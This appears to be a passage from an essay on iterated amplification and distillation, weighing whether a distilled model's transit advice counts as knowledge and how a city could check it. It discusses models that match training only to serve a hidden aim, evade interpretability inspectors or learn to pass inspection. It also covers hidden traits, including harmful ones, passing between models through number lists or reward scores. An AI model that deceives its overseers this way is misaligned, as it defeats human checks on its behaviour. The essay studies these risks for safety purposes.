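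Inner alignment is a separate problem because X would become HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real X can match the tree throughout training for other reasons. For example, it might have learned the shortcut that works only on loops of six, if training contained no others. More worryingly, it might choose its answers for their consequences and match the tree only because doing so served some aim of its own during training. A low t is some evidence that the target is good, and a low d shows that X matches it on familiar questions, but neither rules out this second possibility.

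Hubinger would therefore like X to be *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's consequences. Checking for this might be easier than looking for deception directly. In one of his proposals, H and an earlier X inspect the new model at regular intervals, using tools that reveal its inner workings. These inspectors are at least as capable as any team the model has learned to imitate. But the model may have become more capable than those teams by finding a more compact way to do their work, and a deceptive model may be better at hiding its deception than the inspectors are at finding it.

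Another proposal is to make the inspectors' verdict part of the training, so that X learns both to imitate the team and to satisfy the inspectors. This could prevent deception from developing, but it could also teach X to pass inspection without being myopic.

Developers can also train X on a wider range of questions, so that fewer questions are unfamiliar when people use it, but some will always fall outside that range.

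### Matching outputs with different insides

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show how much two models can differ while matching the same teacher. Their teacher had learned from a billion tokens of English text and no Korean. They trained two students to match its outputs on both languages, one starting with random weights and the other having already learned from a billion tokens of each language. Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, so neither gave any sign of knowing Korean.

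Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had previously been trained on Korean learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher. A parallel experiment with multiplication and division had the same result. Although both students agreed with the teacher, one still had an ability that its outputs did not reveal.

The 2018 model X started with random weights. A model that advises on transit would almost certainly start as a pretrained language model, with many abilities and habits that no one in the tree has. Training the model to match the tree's answers may suppress these without removing them, and later training could bring them back.

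Starting from random weights has the opposite effect. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous skill, but a little further training usually restores it. Lee and colleagues suppressed a skill in this way and then distilled the model into a fresh network. The new network took much longer to relearn the skill, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never had it. They also tried a method that needs less compute, in which they partly damaged the suppressed model's weights before distillation. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, this made hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking harder to restore, but lowered its score on the general test MMLU by 4.88% on average. They used far less data than the model's original training did, which may explain the loss.

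### Traits that pass without appearing in the data

A fresh student can leave behind what its teacher's outputs do not show. In an effect called *subliminal learning*, a student picks up something that does not seem to be in the outputs either. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
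2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. The experimenters discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. A student trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction.
5. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student often names the teacher's favourite animal more than it did before. In the original experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Harmful behaviour could pass between them in the same way as a preference for cats. Anyone who compared the two models only on lists of numbers would have found nothing wrong.

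Students may not pick up exactly the teacher's attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of a teacher that loved it named as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the effect also spreads, in clusters, to traits similar to the teacher's.

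Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments with small open models, it appeared only when they used LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training a small add-on to the weights, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one setting, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the opening instruction was the same as in training, but 12.9% of the time when there was none, close to the original model's 8.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them.

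Training data can carry a trait even when a student trained on them shows no sign of it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the written instruction that best predicted a set of number lists. In their main test, this instruction named the teacher's preferred animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method also worked on data from which an ordinary student had learned no preference, and small changes to the student's training then brought the preference out. They also cite later work in which traits passed between different base models when the training questions covered many subjects.

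Scores can also pass on a trait. This is relevant to IDA because Christiano and colleagues expected that in many applications X would learn from a reward based on the team's judgement rather than by copying its answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote made-up words or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The student never saw any text from the judge, but its own preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small, and in several versions the animal the student named did not measurably change. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in a different model family.

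H is not a language model, so his quirks are unlikely to reach X through an effect that depends on a shared base model. But the helpers and H′, the model that stands in for H, may well come from the same base model as X. Most of the text X learns from would then come from models that share its base, and the effect is strongest in that case.

Whether a hidden trait could pass to the model also depends on the kind of answer. The team can write only one right answer to "σ⁵(1)?", so only its mistakes could carry a trait. A two-page report on a transit design involves hundreds of choices of wording and emphasis, which could carry a trait without making any verdict in the report wrong, and so without raising t or d.

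Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such traits grow from round to round, as errors can. They gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When every round started from the original model and trained it to imitate those outputs, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In one set of 270 trials, a trait grew substantially in only 12. When the same model continued from round to round and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, traits often grew extreme. Restarting from the original model each round almost always prevented this.

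These experiments measured traits, not mistakes, and had no human or team between one model and the next. They are still relevant to whether developers of IDA should keep training one model or train a new one from scratch each round. The 2018 experiments trained a single X continuously while its target changed. Starting from scratch would take more computation, but a trait could then reach the next model only through the team's answers, where developers can at least look for it.

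## Whether it matters for trust that the model knows

A city that asks X to choose between two transit designs wants to build the better one. On a sceptical view, the city needs only an adviser that is right often enough, and whether X also knows that the second design is better makes no difference to the passengers. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They hold that what matters for ethics and safety is how AI systems affect people and one another, whether or not the systems can form justified beliefs.

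The sceptic can also appeal to Plato's *Meno* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Travellers who follow either guide will arrive, so Socrates concludes that correct opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a modern version, due to Linda Zagzebski, in which a good cup of coffee is no better because the machine that made it is reliable than it would be if the machine usually made bad coffee.

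But the city has to decide whether to rely on X before it can tell whether the verdict is right, and it will have more questions later. It therefore has good reason to care about reliability, as someone buying a coffee machine does. The sceptic already values reliability, so this does not yet show that knowledge adds anything.

The two identical models both answer "400 metres", but one was trained on a tree that read the surveys and the other on a tree that guessed. This difference matters to a city that is unsure whether 400 metres is right, although the sceptic can point out that the city would get the same answers from either model, even if only the first knows the distance. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines that you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and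 see that he is wearing a blindfold. Learning that a model was trained on guesses removes a reason to believe its answer in the same way.

John Hawthorne's work on lotteries suggests another reason to want knowledge. Someone with a lottery ticket should not throw it away just because it will almost certainly lose. She can throw it away if she reads in a reliable newspaper that it has lost, even though a misprint may be more likely than a win. Hawthorne concludes that people deciding what to do should treat something as settled only if they know it. A city that knows only X's error rate may be like the ticket holder before the draw. But it can still take the error rate into account, which is enough for many decisions. Throwing the ticket away may be a mistake simply because she gives up a chance of winning and gains nothing.

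### Answers that survive a challenge

Socrates then compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are useful while they last, but we tend to lose them unless we work out why they are true, which turns them into lasting knowledge. Readers usually take this to mean that knowledge lasts longer, but Bjelde (2024) argues in *The Stability of Knowledge* that they have misunderstood both Meno's question and Socrates' answer.

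Timothy Williamson defends a version of the usual reading. *The Value of Knowledge*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his view that a traveller with only a true belief about the road to Larissa may turn back if the road bends unexpectedly, while one who knows the way is less likely to turn back because of misleading evidence.

*Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation* (Magnus and Cohen, 2003) discusses another of Williamson's examples. A man knocks on your door, and you keep quiet, hoping he will leave. He will take offence only if he still thinks you are at home. If he knows you are, your silence probably won't change his mind. If he believes it because of a faulty inference, he may notice the fault and give up his true belief. Magnus and Cohen reply that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains his offence equally well, whether or not it is knowledge.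 He might also know you are in and still talk himself out of it.

Their reply supports the sceptic, because the city could test directly whether X's answers survive scrutiny. Williamson's idea still helps the city choose the tests. X's weights do not change between questions, so its opinions will not change from one day to the next, but they may change under pressure during a conversation. If X knows that the second design is better, it should usually keep that verdict when someone presents misleading evidence. It should also change its verdict when the facts change, though this prediction comes more from Plato's idea of working out the reasons than from Williamson's.

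| What the user adds | A model that uses the reasons | A model that stored the verdict | A model that defers to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mayor prefers the first design" | Second design | Second design | First design |
| A newspaper column that misquotes the attached budget | Second design | Second design | First design |
| A genuine new tender that makes the second design far too expensive | First design | Second design | First design |

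Only the first model gets all three right. The model that had stored its verdict would do well on a test with only misleading challenges, and the one that defers to the user would do well on a test with only real changes.

Experiments on language models only partly support Williamson's prediction. The stability that Dies and colleagues measured only weakly predicted how models respond to challenges, and models often kept planted falsehoods when challenged. A model that has learned something false may therefore defend it as firmly as something it knows. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, says that when someone knows something, their belief fits the world because all went well in the process that led to it. Challenging X's figure of 400 metres would not show whether the tree had read the surveys.

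### Informants and instruments

Edward Craig starts from what people use the concept of knowledge for. They need true beliefs and often have to get them from others, so they need a way to pick out whom to ask. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain, 2004) sets out his account, in which a good informant has a true belief about the question and a detectable property that correlates with being right about it. She also cooperates and understands why someone wants to know. If you ask her when the next ferry leaves and she sees your bicycle, she may add that the ferry doesn't take bicycles. A thermometer is a mere source of information, because people can read it but it cannot take an interest in why they do.

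Craig ties knowledge to informants. Someone who has no belief about a question is at most a potential source of information about it. The X of 2018 is a source of information, like a thermometer, since it outputs a number and cannot answer questions about that number. A distilled language model is harder to classify because it can answer follow-up questions, and its output may include a question about whether construction costs or running costs matter more to the city. Whether this amounts to understanding what the city wants is as uncertain as whether the model has beliefs.

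The person at the tree's root can understand why the city is asking, but the helpers usually cannot, because they see only their own subquestions. A tree whose copies handle a few words each would be close to an instrument, even with people in every position. Miranda Fricker raises the same issue in *Group Testimony?*, where she asks whether committees, research groups and Wikipedia ever really testify or are only sources from which people take information.

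An instrument can be at least as trustworthy as an informant. Most people would trust a good thermometer over a friend's guess at the temperature, because manufacturers can calibrate thermometers against known temperatures. Nobody can calibrate X this way on the choice between transit designs, so being able to question it matters more, provided its replies reveal what its verdict depends on.

Craig's account also gives the word "know" a practical role. People who recommend an informant often cannot foresee how others will use her information, so a community comes to set a high standard for knowledge. Richard Feldman objects that this standard is too high for everyday questions, such as where to get the best coffee. The standard is more appropriate for a developer who offers the same model to many cities. If she tells them that it knows which designs work, she is vouching for it in places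 and for decisions that she never tested. This partly answers the sceptic. The city does need reliability, but a developer who says the model knows is promising reliability over a wider range of uses than an error rate on familiar questions can support.

### What an outsider has to go on

Some philosophers think people are entitled to believe what they hear unless they have a reason for doubt. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this seem too permissive. Aliens drop a notebook that appears to be written in English and describes tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report but also no good reason to believe it. A city that receives its first verdict from an unfamiliar model is in much the same position, and needs some positive evidence that the model is reliable.

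Goldman asks what evidence laypeople can have when two experts disagree about something they cannot judge for themselves. He lists five kinds, which also apply to the tree and X:

| Evidence | For the tree | For the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A record of each subquestion and answer | An explanation that may not be why it gave the answer |
| Agreement of others | Further copies of H, who share his misconceptions | Further copies with the same weights |
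| Appraisals by other experts | Specialists can check single steps | Specialists can test its answers and examine its internal activity |
| Interests and biases | People can ask who H is and who pays him | Biases may come from training and be hard to find |
| Track record | Earlier answers that later events confirm or refute | The same, plus how often it agrees with the tree |

An argument can help a layperson directly if she can see that its premises are true and support its conclusion. This is usually difficult, because only experts can judge many of the premises. The tree is better suited to this kind of checking than most experts are, because it divides a question until each part is simple enough for one person. If a question goes through six rounds of splitting in two, the tree has 127 copies, but a reader who doubts one figure can trace it from the root to its source by reading seven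 entries.

The record also shows what led to the answer, since each copy had only its question, its own lookups and its helpers' replies to work with. It does not show what a copy was thinking. For example, H may write that passenger numbers decided the matter when his real reason was that he dislikes trams.

How well an expert argues can also be indirect evidence of what she knows. If she rebuts every objection and her rival cannot, a layperson has some reason to think she knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are weak evidence, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing the subject well. The warning applies more strongly to language models, which can write fluently about subjects they often get wrong.

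X's explanations also raise the problem researchers call faithfulness. A faithful explanation gives the reasons that produced the answer, unlike the arguments a model gives for Fermat's theorem after it has answered. Even an accurate account of what a model has worked out internally may be unfaithful. When the chess network found a winning move but chose another, describing the winning line would not have explained its choice.

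Developers can test explanations by changing the question. Suppose 100 of X's reports give passenger numbers as the reason for its verdict. When the developers swap the two designs' passenger numbers and ask again, only 40 verdicts change. In the other 60 cases, something else was probably enough to produce the verdict. The developers can also change a detail that never appears in X's explanations, for example by putting a famous firm's name on the first design. If this changes 15 verdicts and none of the explanations includes the name, those explanations leave out a cause. Such tests measure how often X's explanations are faithful, but the city can't use them to determine whether the particular explanation it received is faithful.

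An unfaithful explanation may still be useful. If the city's engineers check the argument and find it sound, they have good reason to accept the verdict, however X reached it. But they can't infer that X will be right next time, because the argument they checked may have nothing to do with how X chooses.

**Agreement.** Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right 90% of the time, so is each follower, but hearing the same opinion from a hundred followers adds nothing to hearing it from the guru. He shows this with Bayes's rule. Let T be the claim that the second design is better, and let A and B be the events that two advisers say it is. Their agreement multiplies the odds of T by

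[P(A | T) / P(A | not T)] × [P(B | A and T) / P(B | A and not T)]

The second factor is 1, and so makes no difference, if the second adviser is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Suppose each adviser is right 90% of the time, whichever design is better, and the odds start out even:

| Second adviser | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Probability of T after both favour the second design |
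|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Shares most of the first's errors | 98% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Always gives the same answer | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

The first adviser alone would already make the probability 90%. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. But whatever is true of human followers, the last row applies to identical runs of X. Copies of H are more like the middle row.

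John Pollock suggested that we may treat experts as independent until we have evidence otherwise. Goldman replies that people in the same field often share influences, and copies of one person share nearly all of theirs. A second opinion would be worth more if it came from someone who had used different surveys or had looked for faults in the reasons for the first opinion before accepting it.

Goldman thinks that when an expert with proven ability trains others, we can plausibly infer that her students have similar information and methods. This inference is weaker for X, because it learned from the tree's answers without learning the tree's methods.

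Interests can also distort advice. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A city can find out whether a tram manufacturer employs H more easily than it can find out whether X has picked up a preference for trams from the model it started as. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, and any bias of H's would be present throughout the tree.

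A track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Transit designs are harder to check than eclipse predictions, because the city builds only one design and never learns how the other would have done. But the city can still compare forecast costs and passenger numbers with the actual ones. X can easily produce such forecasts for hundreds of past projects, though they are good evidence only if X did not learn the outcomes in training.

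### Running the tree on a sample

Developers could let X answer every question and run the tree on a few of them as a check. If each question has a 1 in 50 chance of also going to the tree, and the tree costs 1,000 times as much to run as X, this arrangement costs about 2% of what running the tree on every question would.

For the checked questions, the city gets back the record, which contains an argument that people can inspect. When X and the tree disagree, the record helps show which one is wrong. The checks also cover the questions planners ask, which may differ from those in training. If the program chooses which questions to check only after X has answered, X cannot behave better on just those questions. Planners can also send an important question to the tree before they act on X's answer.

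Random checks are much better at finding a bad habit than a single bad mistake:

| Answers in a year on which X differs from the tree | Chance that the checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

A check works best when people fill the whole tree. This may be possible for the tree with 127 copies, but a tree with 20 levels of splitting would need over two million people. People would probably take the top positions and leave the rest to X, so their check could repeat X's errors on the simpler questions. They could instead follow one line of questions all the way down, which would take only 21 people, but they would miss any mistake elsewhere.

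When nobody checks a question, the city still has only X's answer and any explanation X gives. Checking can confirm an answer, but it doesn't show how X reached it, because the record contains the tree's reasons, not X's.

Agreement is also weak evidence that the tree is right, because X learned from the tree and may be repeating its mistakes, like the guru's follower. Reading the record is a better check than comparing answers. If people see that a copy gave 400 metres without reading any surveys, they can have someone read the surveys. Marchal and colleagues similarly want AI systems to be open to falsification, with technical ways to trace where their information came from.

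However, a new run does not show how the tree worked when X was trained. Suppose the original copy guessed 400 metres, and this time a copy reads the surveys and gets the same figure. The city now has good reason to use 400 metres in its plans. But X's weights and answer have not changed, so if X did not know the distance before the check, it still does not know it.
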